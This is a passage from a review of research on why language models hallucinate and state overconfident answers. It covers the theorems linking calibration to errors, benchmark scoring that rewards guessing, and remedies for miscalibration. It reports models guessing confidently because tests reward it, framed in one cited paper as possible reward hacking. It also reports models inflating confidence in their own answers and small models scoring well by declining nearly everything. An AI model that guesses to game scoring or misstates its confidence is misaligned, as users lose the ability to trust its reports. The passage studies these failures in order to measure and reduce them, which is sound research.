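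The proof treats the two kinds of sorting mistake separately. If the model accepts an error as valid, it gave that error a probability above the threshold, so it generates the error at least twice as often as the error comes up in the sorting task. If the model rejects valid texts, it gave each of them very little probability. But a calibrated model gives the texts below the threshold the same total probability as they have in the training data. Little of that total goes to the valid texts, so the rest must go to errors.

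Calibration is essential here, because a model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors. Such a model has a large δ unless the training data consist mostly of such replies. Kalai and his co-authors expect δ to be small after the first stage of training, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would improve its predictions. Since δ uses only one threshold, a small δ is a much weaker condition than a small ECE.

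### Facts that appear only once

The second theorem gives the number of errors to expect for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. It uses the singleton rate, which is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data divided by the number of training examples. If the data contain 1,000 birthday statements, and 200 of them are the only mention of a person's birthday, the singleton rate is 0.2.

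A model may well memorise those 200 birthdays, but their number indicates how many birthdays are missing from the data altogether. Alan Turing showed that the share of observations seen exactly once in a sample estimates the chance that the next observation will be new. Here, about 20% of further questions would concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen. A calibrated model answers such questions about as often as similar questions are answered in the training data, and nearly all of its answers are wrong. The model should therefore give wrong birthdays at least about 20% of the time.

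The exact bound is lower:

share of errors ≥ singleton rate − 2 ÷ (wrong answers per question) − (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N − δ

N is the number of training examples, and the bound holds with at least 99% probability. With a singleton rate of 0.2, 364 wrong dates per person and δ at zero, the lower bound on the error rate is 18% for 100 million examples but only about 8% for one million. The theorem assumes that each right answer is random and unrelated to the others, that it can be written in only one way, and that users ask about each fact as often as it appears in the training data. Kalai and colleagues concede that this last assumption is unrealistic, but expect more errors where it fails. They also cite experiments by Miao and Kearns that largely confirm the link between singletons, calibration and errors.

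The bound is only a minimum. Country capitals appear many times in the training data, so their singleton rate is close to zero and the theorem does not explain why a model would answer Sydney. It also does not explain invented references to books and articles, since most publications are mentioned in several places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is a less reliable store of titles than a database. Their clear example of a design that cannot represent what it needs to is the trigram model, an older type that uses only the previous two words. It cannot distinguish "She lost it and was completely out of" from "He lost it and was completely out of", so if both sentences are equally common, it will choose wrongly between "her mind" and "his mind" at least half the time. Models can also repeat false statements from their training data, which the proof excludes by assumption.

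These theorems explain where many wrong answers come from, but not why assistants express confidence in them. A wrong answer need not be overconfident. The model that picks a birthday at random gives its choice a probability of 1/365, which accurately reflects its chance of being right. It becomes overconfident only if it presents the date as a fact or states high confidence in it.

### Why guessing pays on most tests

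The theorems do not make errors inevitable for assistants. Developers could build a system that never states a falsehood by having it look up answers in a database and otherwise reply "I don't know". It would not be calibrated as the proof defines the term, but an assistant doesn't have to be. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* therefore asks why post-training, which reduces these errors, has not taught models to decline to answer whenever they are unsure.

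If a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, while declining scores 0. As long as some answer has any chance of being right, guessing scores better on average than declining. This holds whatever the model knows, and also for models with web search whenever the search fails to settle the question.

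The authors then checked ten benchmarks that appear on influential leaderboards or in developers' reports. Nine, including Humanity's Last Exam, gave no credit for declining to answer. The tenth, WildBench, has a model judge mark replies from 1 to 10. Its instructions suggest a 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user and a 5 or 6 for a fair reply with factual errors, so an invented answer may still earn more than "I don't know".

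The last step is the claim that developers choose training data, methods and models by these scores, and so end up with models that guess. This is plausible, but the mathematics does not prove it. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) objects that the analysis names two causes, missing knowledge and a reward for guessing, but never separates them by experiment. The paper's own design compares questions about obscure things that exist with questions that have no answer. The model knows about equally little in both cases, but an honest reply to one differs from an honest reply to the other.

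*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) agrees that marking answers as simply right or wrong encourages guessing, but adds that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Post-training on their ratings could therefore produce confident guessing even if every benchmark gave credit for declining to answer. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that training with a moderate reward for declining to answer significantly reduced wrong answers.

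### The price of a wrong answer

A test can discourage guessing by deducting marks for wrong answers, as earlier versions of the American SAT did. The right deduction depends on how sure a model should be before it answers. Call this threshold t. With 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and a cost of L for a wrong answer, an answer with a chance p of being right is worth:

p − (1 − p) × L

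The expected score is zero at p = t if the penalty L = t ÷ (1 − t). With that penalty, answering has a positive expected score only when the chance of being right is above t.

| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Average value of a 60% guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary marking) | 0 | +0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 |

At a threshold of 0.75, a guess with a 60% chance of being right scores an average of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should decline. (The 2025 paper mistakenly gives the penalty at this threshold as 2, but the 2026 version has 3.) A test can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving 1 for a right answer, the threshold t for declining and 0 for a wrong answer.

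Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea. Kalai and his co-authors add that tests should state the penalty in the question, and that existing benchmarks should adopt this instead of leaving it to special tests for hallucination. A model can't adjust to a hidden penalty, so a cautious model does best at some penalties and a bolder one at others. Stating the penalty makes one policy best throughout, which is to answer whenever the chance of being right exceeds the threshold set by the penalty. Researchers can then vary the threshold and see whether a model declines more often as the penalty rises, which tests its confidence through its choices without asking it for a number.

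A penalty for wrong answers deters a model from guessing only if its confidence is lower when it is likely to be wrong. Suppose a model assigns 95% confidence to answers that are right 60% of the time, and each right answer earns 1 point while each wrong one loses 9. Based on the model's confidence, answering has an expected score of 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points, so it should answer. It would actually lose an average of 3 points per answer, so the penalty exposes its overconfidence without giving it a reason to decline.

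### SimpleQA with and without a stated penalty

In 2024 OpenAI released SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions that Chhikara also used. It was an early test to mark answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted, but developers often quote only the share of correct answers, contrary to what the test's creators intended.

Kalai and colleagues showed how much that share can hide when they ran two of OpenAI's smaller models on the full set, with no instructions about guessing.

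| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini is better than GPT-5-mini, but it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. OpenAI still released GPT-5-mini after o4-mini, so a developer can accept lower accuracy in return for fewer errors.

They also tested four larger models in February 2026. The two published scores are the percentage of right answers, and that percentage minus the percentage of wrong answers. The other two percentage columns here were calculated from those scores and may be off by a point or two because of rounding.

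| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right minus wrong | Right minus wrong, penalty stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 43 | 46 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 5 | 18 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 2 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 7 | 14 |

Claude Opus 4.5 is 12 points behind GPT-5 and Grok 4 on accuracy, but slightly ahead of both once wrong answers are penalised. The researchers used default settings and did not equalise costs, so this is not a controlled comparison between companies. The effect of stating the penalty is easier to interpret, because each model is compared with itself. For the last column, the researchers told each model in the question that declining would earn half a point, which is equivalent to a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer. All four models did better, so some of their wrong answers were guesses that they could withhold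 when told the scoring rule.

When the stated threshold rose to 0.75 and 0.9, the models declined more often, but all four still scored below zero, which is what they would have scored by declining every question. A calibrated model that follows the rule cannot lose points on average, so these models were either too sure of their answers or failed to act on their doubts. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* also found that models failed to act on their doubts. Ordinary marking may have encouraged both faults during development, but changing the rules in the prompt does not undo them.

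The same experiment tested whether accuracy scores discourage developers from adopting a remedy. Each model answered a question twice and compared its two answers. If they agreed, it gave the first; otherwise, it declined to answer. With no penalty stated, this method cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from 28% to about 9% but lowered its accuracy from 71% to 61%. GPT-5's wrong answers fell from 44% to about 14% and its accuracy from 49% to 42%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method for all four models.

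When the question stated the scoring rule, the method raised every model's score at every penalty, including zero. The small gains at zero, of one or two points, don't show that declining to answer helps, because the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of declining. The results with a nonzero penalty do support the argument, though almost any method that removes more wrong answers than right ones would do well under such rules.

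Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely tell a chatbot how serious a mistake would be, so a test without a stated penalty is closer to ordinary use than the tests they propose. A model that sensibly declines to answer when given a threshold may still guess when a user asks a question without one.

### AA-Omniscience and the hallucination rate

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025. Its questions cover business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and the sciences. Models have to answer from memory, without search tools or supporting documents (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025).

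The benchmark has three main scores, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as follows. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The net score, called the AA-Omniscience Index in version 1, is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it runs from −100 to 100. The hallucination rate covers only the questions that the model did not get right:

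hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly right + declined)

Suppose model A answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and 40 wrongly, and declines 10. Model B answers 40 correctly and 10 wrongly, and declines 50. Model C declines all 100.

| Score | Model A | Model B | Declines everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 40% | 0% |
| Net score | 10 | 30 | 0 |
| Hallucination rate | 80% | 17% | 0% |
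| Points if a wrong answer costs 3 | −70 | 10 | 0 |

Model A has the higher accuracy and model B the higher net score. The order changes when the penalty for a wrong answer is a third of a point, which corresponds to a threshold of 25%. Model A is the better choice only for a user who accepts answers that are less than 25% likely to be right. The net score deducts one point for a wrong answer, so it still rewards a guess that is 60% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues consider the net score better than ordinary marking but too lenient for some uses. They note that Anthropic uses this kind of score in its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6.

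The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly, including those it didn't answer at all. Model B's rate is 17%, but 20% of the answers it gave were wrong (10 of 50), and it answered 10% of all questions wrongly. In *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, Voss (2026) describes Google's model as hallucinating on 4.2% of factual questions. Voss also reports that it answered at least 45% correctly, so the 4.2% applies to at most 55% of the questions, and the model gave wrong answers to no more than about 2.3% of all questions.

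Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones when the benchmark launched. A model that declined every question would have ranked fourth on the index. By April 2026, according to Artificial Analysis, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 57%, and Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 17%.

Version 1.1, from October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy, leaving 3,000. Most models score lower on it than on version 1. On Artificial Analysis' page in December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting leads with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each. Across 86 models, the average difference between scores on the published and private questions is 0.2 points, so there is little sign that developers have trained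 on the published answers.

Fable's accuracy of 79% and net score of 67 imply that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly and declined or got partly right about 9%. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't get right, is therefore about 57% (12 of 21), compared with 4% for the two Gemini models. Fable is the most knowledgeable model on the list, but it still guesses on most of the questions it can't answer. It still has the highest net score because there are so few of these questions.

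A model's hallucination rate can rise even when the model improves. If model B learns ten of the answers it used to decline, it has 50 right, 10 wrong and 40 declined. Its rate rises from 17% to 20% because the same ten errors are now divided by the 50 questions it didn't answer correctly, instead of 60. This also affects Artificial Analysis' overall ranking of models. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% and the hallucination rate, subtracted from 1, a weight of 5%. If Fable correctly answered one more question in every 100 instead of declining it, it would gain 0.10 points for accuracy and lose about 0.14 for its higher hallucination rate. A model that declines everything would get 5 of the 15 available points, only one fewer than model A.

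### Doubt that these tests do not record

Tests that count right, wrong and declined answers show whether a model answered, but not how sure it was. If the question is what the capital of Australia is, "Sydney, without question" and "Possibly Sydney, but please check" would normally both count as wrong. Two models with identical counts could average 55% and 95% confidence in their wrong answers, and only a test of stated confidence or token probability would show the difference. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* acknowledges that a model can also express doubt by leaving out a detail, asking a question, or replying "sometime in autumn" instead of inventing a date. Such replies don't fit well into the three categories. The categories also treat all mistakes alike, although a wrong capacity limit for a lift is more dangerous than a wrong expansion of an acronym.

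A model can also get a low hallucination rate by declining too many questions. Small models know few of the answers, so they can reach a low rate by declining nearly everything. In June 2026 the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' list was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. On the December list another small model, LFM3-1.7B, is third with 8%, just behind the two Gemini models. The rate does not show how many answers users lose because a model declined questions it could have answered.

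GPT-5-mini mostly declined SimpleQA questions that it would have got wrong. When Kalai and colleagues repeated the test and told the model that only right answers would count, it declined 1.5% of the questions instead of 63.2%. Its right answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, slightly above the 20.2% that o4-mini got with the same instruction, but its wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. Only about 9% of the additional answers were right, compared with 43% of those it gave without the instruction.

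## Attempts to bring confidence into line with accuracy

Stating a penalty for wrong answers in the prompt makes a model decline to answer more often, but it does not correct overconfidence. Researchers have tried to correct it by rescaling confidence scores, changing the model's internal activity and training the model further. When a remedy targets a suspected cause of overconfidence, the results are also evidence about whether that cause is real.

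A model's calibration error can fall without the model getting better at spotting its mistakes. A remedy that gives every answer the same confidence can bring the ECE to 0, but the user still can't tell which answers are wrong. To help the user tell them apart, the remedy has to lower confidence more on wrong answers than on right ones, which would raise the AUROC.

### Why post-training may raise confidence

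Many developers post-train an assistant with a reward model, a separate model trained on human choices between pairs of replies to score new ones. The assistant learns to write replies that score well. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models favour confident wording. They took pairs of replies from a standard test set and added a confidence rating to each reply, from 7 to 10 for high confidence or 0 to 3 for low. When two replies were identical apart from this rating, the reward models consistently scored the more confident one higher, even if the reply was the worse of its original pair. For example, "Sydney. Confidence: 9" would tend to score higher than "Sydney. Confidence: 2".

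This bias encourages a model to state high confidence, but how much overconfidence it causes is less clear. Leng and colleagues write that ordinary training with a reward model worsened calibration, but their results for Llama 3 8B mostly show the opposite, with ECE falling in nine of twelve comparisons. On school maths problems that the model reasoned through, accuracy rose from 55% to 74% and ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.26. Adding ECE to accuracy gives a mean confidence of about 98% before this training and almost 100% after it. Because confidence was already near the top of the scale before training, the reward model cannot have been the main cause of overconfidence on these problems.

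The researchers then retrained the reward model to prefer high confidence on good replies and low confidence on bad ones. In a second method, they left the reward model unchanged and adjusted its scores according to the stated confidence. When Llama answered directly on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, the first method cut its ECE from 0.173 to 0.121 and the second cut it to 0.046. The AUROC was 0.58 after ordinary training, 0.56 with the first method and 0.58 with the second. Both methods made the model less confident overall, but no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

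A different mechanism may affect the probabilities a model computes. If 70% of raters prefer one reply to another, a calibrated model would give the preferred reply 70% of their combined probability. Post-training on such pairs tends to push that share well above 70%. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* that this "preference collapse" carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts most of its probability on one letter whether or not it is correct. They call the problem universal, but they picked four models with notably poor calibration and left out the official Llama 3.1 8B because its calibration was decent.

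### Rescaling and fine-tuning

Temperature scaling is the usual remedy for probabilities that are too concentrated. It raises each option's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. With T = 2, probabilities of 0.9 for Sydney and 0.1 for Canberra become 0.75 and 0.25. The developer chooses the T that gives the lowest ECE on a set of questions with known answers. Scaling doesn't change which answer the model prefers, so it doesn't change the model's accuracy.

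Xiao and colleagues compared this with fine-tuning, in which they trained the models further on 3,000 multiple-choice questions and the letters of the correct answers. They tested both methods on new questions from the same three sources and on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions they had not used in training.

| Model | ECE before | Temperature scaling | Fine-tuning | ARC: before | ARC: temperature scaling | ARC: fine-tuning |
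|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

Fine-tuning did better for every model on familiar kinds of question, but on ARC-Challenge it was clearly better for two models and no better for the other two. The researchers also trained a model only to reduce its calibration error. The model drifted towards random guessing, with 25% accuracy and an ECE near zero, so a training method that targets calibration also has to reward right answers.

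### Components that raise stated confidence

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) searched two small models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, for the internal parts that raise stated confidence. Each model answered a factual question and then, in a separate step, stated its confidence from 0 to 99.

For every wrong answer, the researchers reran the second step with the correct answer in place of the model's own. Just before the model wrote a number, they measured how strongly it leaned towards high numbers such as 85 over low ones such as 15. They kept the cases in which the swap sharply reduced this lean. They then compared internal activity between the two runs to estimate how much each connection between the model's components contributed to the difference.

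Cutting the 3,000 most important connections in each network, under 0.6% of the total, removed 74% to 79% of the bias towards high numbers. In Qwen, eight of the ten most important components on one set of questions were also in the top ten on the other two sets.

The researchers then tried steering, which others have also used against self-preference. They averaged the difference in activity between the original and swapped runs, and subtracted a fraction of that average from the top ten components while the model stated its confidence. The answers did not change, because the model had already given them.

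| Model | Questions | ECE before | ECE after | Brier before | Brier after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | PopQA | 0.492 | 0.111 | 0.430 | 0.130 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | NQOpen | 0.551 | 0.103 | 0.485 | 0.159 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | MMLU | 0.281 | 0.188 | 0.310 | 0.263 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | PopQA | 0.570 | 0.020 | 0.495 | 0.161 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | NQOpen | 0.507 | 0.088 | 0.453 | 0.199 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MMLU | 0.171 | 0.074 | 0.265 | 0.242 |

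These results use the steering strength that gave the lowest ECE on the same questions, so they somewhat overstate the benefit. The effects are still large, and they show that these components help to cause the high numbers, but they don't show that steering helps a model recognise its errors. For Llama on PopQA, a set of factual questions, slightly stronger steering lowered the ECE from 0.063 to 0.020 but raised the Brier score from 0.146, which suggests that the confidences had become less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

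Platt scaling, a much simpler method than steering, achieved a lower ECE in all four cases where Zhao and colleagues compared the two, with ECEs of 0.008 to 0.036 against 0.020 to 0.103 for steering. It uses answers already marked right or wrong to fit an S-shaped curve that converts each stated confidence into a probability. Because the curve rises, it leaves the order of the confidences unchanged, so the gains came entirely from correcting their level. The researchers present steering as evidence about the mechanism and do not claim it is the best remedy.

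Qwen had answered "architect" when asked for the occupation of Henry Feilden, a politician. As a control, the researchers replaced wrong answers like this one with the correct answer, a rewording of it ("political leader"), another plausible wrong answer ("priest") or something unrelated ("board game"). The lean towards high confidence fell by 8.5 points on their scale with the correct answer, 7.7 with the plausible wrong answer and 8.7 with the unrelated one. The components therefore seem to raise confidence in whatever the model itself answered, whether or not it is true. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues changed confidence by presenting the model's answer as the user's, without altering the answer.

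The control covers only one model and one set of questions, and the researchers selected cases in which the truth lowered the model's confidence. In other cases the truth raised it, and an entirely different ten components mattered most. Another part of the network may therefore respond to whether an answer is correct.

### Accuracy and confidence as separate directions

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) looked for that kind of information in Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. At each layer, a model represents its input as a list of thousands of numbers. A linear probe is a set of weights for these numbers, chosen so that the weighted sum predicts something of interest. The weights define a direction in the model's internal space.

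The researchers trained one probe to predict, from the model's activity just before it began to answer, how often the model would solve a problem in 50 attempts. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with actual accuracy. A second probe predicted the confidence the model would state. The cosine similarity between the two probes' directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was below 0.04 at every layer.

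Random directions in such a large space are also nearly at right angles, so a value close to 0 means only that the two are about as unrelated as random directions would be. Miao and Ungar confirmed this by comparing sets of ten directions for each quantity. The average angle between the sets was 76 to 80 degrees, compared with 79 for random sets. They conclude that the model has information about its likely accuracy but does not use it when stating its confidence.

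With a different way of computing the directions, the similarity reached +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, and −0.63 when the prompt also asked for a solution. Miao and Ungar attribute this to interference from reasoning. However, their combined prompt asks for the confidence rating before the solution, so the model has not yet worked through the problem when it writes the rating.

To correct this, the researchers first use the accuracy probe to estimate the model's chance of solving a problem. They then steer the model's stated confidence towards that estimate, using a strength that produced the desired confidence level on earlier problems. On MATH, a set of competition problems, this reduced the ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. The paper describes these as four- to sevenfold reductions, but they range from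 3.4-fold to 10.6-fold.

Unlike a uniform cut, this method can lower confidence on one problem and raise it on another. But the estimate comes from the probe, and steering only makes the model write it, when a program could print it directly. The researchers also trained the probe on MATH problems with known solutions and measured the improvement in calibration only on MATH. A steering direction from MATH changed stated confidence on other question sets too, but that doesn't show that calibration improved there.

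### Rewards for accurate confidence

Training can give the model itself a reason to state a suitable number. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model reason, answer and state a confidence q between 0 and 1. They then gave it this reward:

reward = outcome − (q − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the second term is the Brier score of a single answer. A wrong answer at 95% confidence earns −0.90 and a wrong answer at 10% earns −0.01. If an answer has a chance p of being right, its expected reward works out as:

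p² − (q − p)²

The model's expected score is therefore highest when its stated confidence q equals p, its probability of being right. With a 60% chance of being right, its expected score is 0.36 if it states 60% and only 0.24 if it states 95%. When q = p, the expected score is p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

The logarithmic score, for example, lacks this second property. If it replaces the Brier score, an answer with a 50% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 50% has an expected reward of 0.5 + ln 0.5, or −0.19. The model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence, which has a reward of 0.

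The Brier reward is closely related to tests that penalise wrong answers. Suppose a test has a threshold t, and the model answers only if its stated confidence is at least t. It earns 1 − t for a right answer, loses t for a wrong one and gets 0 for declining. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) shows that Damani and colleagues' reward is exactly twice this score averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1.

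Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from many questions so the model would sometimes lack the information it needed. They also tested the model on six other question sets.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Other sets: accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
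|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Added Brier term | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The middle row also provides evidence about what causes overconfidence. Adding ECE to accuracy gives a mean confidence of about 93% before training and close to 100% after training with a reward for correct answers alone, on both HotpotQA and the other sets. Confidence rose even though the reward did not depend on stated confidence and involved no human preferences. Post-training can therefore increase overconfidence without a reward model that favors confident wording.

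The Brier term also raised the AUROC, so it did more than lower the model's confidence. Some of the gain on HotpotQA could come from learning that missing paragraphs make a question hard, but the AUROC was almost as high on the other sets. That result is stronger evidence of a real improvement than a fall in ECE alone. But the ECE on those sets was still 0.21, so the model's ability to rank its answers transferred better than its level of confidence.

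Later work has tried to improve on this reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) also has the model state a confidence in its reasoning, separate from its confidence in the answer. The usual training procedure generates several responses to each question and reinforces the ones with higher rewards. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that the model can therefore learn only from confidences it already produces. If every response to a question states 95%, the model cannot learn from them that 40% would have earned a higher reward.

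### A failed plan for Gemma

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment that also failed because there were too few low confidences. Google's Gemma 3 4B stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of 1,000 trivia questions but got 57.2% right. Cacioli had it answer 2,000 other trivia questions ten times each. He set a target confidence for each question, from 5% if all ten answers were wrong to 95% if all ten were right, and trained the model to give its most common answer with that confidence.

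He had planned to use only questions on which the model's most common answer was right, to avoid teaching it wrong answers. As a result, nearly all the targets were high, and the model could do well by always stating 95%. Its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and its accuracy by 7.6 percentage points. Under the preregistered plan, this result ended the experiment.

Cacioli then trained the model on all 2,000 questions. The AUROC rose to 0.774, while a control model trained on the same targets in random order stayed at 0.501. The trained model gave almost every answer a confidence of either 5% or 95%. It was right on 22.3% of the answers at 5% and 77.1% of those at 95%, so neither confidence level was well calibrated. Accuracy again fell, to 49.7%.

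Before training, at least 405 of the model's 1,000 test answers were wrong with near-maximum confidence. After training, about 114 were wrong with 95% confidence, but the model also gave about 110 right answers a confidence of only 5%. Cacioli did not plan this second analysis in advance, and it rests on one training run of one small model, so it needs replication.

Cacioli set the targets by counting right answers, so they do not measure consistency alone, despite the paper's title. A model that wrongly answers "Sydney" ten times is perfectly consistent, but its target would be 5%. The experiment therefore shows what a small model can learn when an answer key is used to identify its repeated errors. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that was not in the training data, the AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616.

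### Errors that a model repeats

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, examined what a model learns from this kind of training. They trained ten open-weight models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions about general academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic. The models made each prediction before answering, and the researchers read it from a trained probe instead of asking the models to state it as a number. They kept whole topics out of training to use in the test.

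Accuracy here means the probability that a model assigns to the correct option. Before training, the models' stated confidence correlated with accuracy at 0.04 on the test topics. After training, the probe's predictions correlated with it at 0.73. The two figures come from different ways of measuring confidence, but every model improved on every set of questions.

The researchers then compared the predictions with consistency, which measures how strongly a model concentrates its probability on one option. It is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability. Suppose a model gives Sydney 97% and three other cities, including Canberra, 1% each. Its consistency is 0.88 and its accuracy is 0.01. If it gave Canberra the 97% instead, its accuracy would be 0.97 but its consistency would still be 0.88.

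On medical topics outside the training data, Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The model often predicted high accuracy on questions where it reliably chose a wrong option, and it never predicted less than 25%, the level of random guessing. On arithmetic, the predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The arithmetic test used easy multiplications, and the training data included harder multiplications and easy additions, so the test questions closely resembled ones the model had learned from.

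The same pattern appeared when the researchers tested models on a different subject. After training on arithmetic, the models' predictions tracked accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on medical and academic questions. Predictions came to follow consistency early in training, and the models learned how accurate they were on particular kinds of question later. Yax and colleagues infer that a model can use its own consistency on any question, but needs examples to learn which of its consistent answers are wrong.

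This is compatible with large gains in calibration. Suppose a model states 95% confidence in each of 100 answers. On 70 questions it would give the same answer every time, and 60 of those answers are right. On the other 30 its answers vary, and six are right. If training teaches it to state 86% when it is consistent and 20% when it is not, its ECE falls from 0.29 to almost 0. It becomes much less confident in 24 wrong answers. But the ten wrong answers it repeats every time still get 86%, the same as the 60 right ones it repeats, because consistency does not distinguish them.

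The most confident errors may therefore be the hardest to remove, at least in subjects where developers lack questions with known answers. Damani and colleagues' improvement on unfamiliar questions is consistent with this, because an average AUROC of 0.68 could come mostly from lower confidence in answers that vary between attempts. Yax and colleagues tested fairly small models that answered without reasoning, so a model that works through a problem or looks up the answer might still catch a repeated error. Temperature and Platt scaling cannot single out such errors, because they make the same adjustment to right and wrong answers that had the same original confidence.

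## Experiments that change only who is credited with the answer

Zhao and colleagues' steering experiments suggest that a model is confident in an answer partly because it gave that answer. Researchers can test this by keeping an answer fixed and changing only its apparent author. A model has the same information about Australia whether "Sydney" appears as its own answer or as a user's. If its confidence changes, the cause must be the attribution or some other difference between the prompts. Extra confidence in an answer because it is credited to the model would link overconfidence and self-preference, since it would be an example of both.

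### The same answer in the assistant's turn and the user's

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used two prompts for each multiple-choice question. In one, the user asks the question, the assistant's turn contains an answer, and the user then asks about confidence in it. In the other, a single user message contains the question, the answer and the request for confidence. They inserted each of the four options in turn as the answer and measured confidence as P(True), a percentage and a verbal grade.

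The six post-trained models were more confident in answers when these appeared in the assistant's turn, on average by 15.8 percentage points with P(True), 18.1 with percentages and 26.8 with verbal grades. Every model showed the effect with every method, but it ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B's percentages to 46.1 for Qwen3 30B's verbal grades. For GPT-5.2, the only commercial model in the study, confidence rose by 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points respectively. The average rises were between 7.5 and 19.6 points on school maths problems, questions about common misconceptions, and exam questions without answer options.

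Post-training raised the average ECE by 13.1 points even when the models received the questions as plain text and the researchers measured confidence by the probabilities of the answer letters. Adding the chat markers raised it by only another 2.7 points.

The next table gives the average ECE when the researchers asked about confidence explicitly.

| Model and position of the answer | P(True) | Percentage | Verbal grade |
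|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, plain text | 0.096 | 0.393 | 0.340 |
| Post-trained, plain text | 0.272 | 0.549 | 0.453 |
| Post-trained, assistant's turn | 0.288 | 0.608 | 0.501 |
| Post-trained, user's turn | 0.190 | 0.429 | 0.240 |

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call post-training the root cause of the miscalibration. That explanation fits the results for P(True), where the error roughly triples between the first and third rows. It fits the other two methods less well, because the base models' errors were about two thirds the size of the post-trained models' errors in normal use.

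### Presenting the answer as the user's

The last row of the table suggests a simple remedy, in which a program opens a new conversation after the model has answered, puts the question and answer into a user message, and asks the model how confident it is in the answer. This requires no training and works through an ordinary chat interface. Compared with leaving the answer in the assistant's turn, it lowered the average ECE by 0.098, 0.179 and 0.261 for the three methods. The post-trained models were then better calibrated than the base models with verbal grades, but with P(True) their calibration error was still twice that of the base models.

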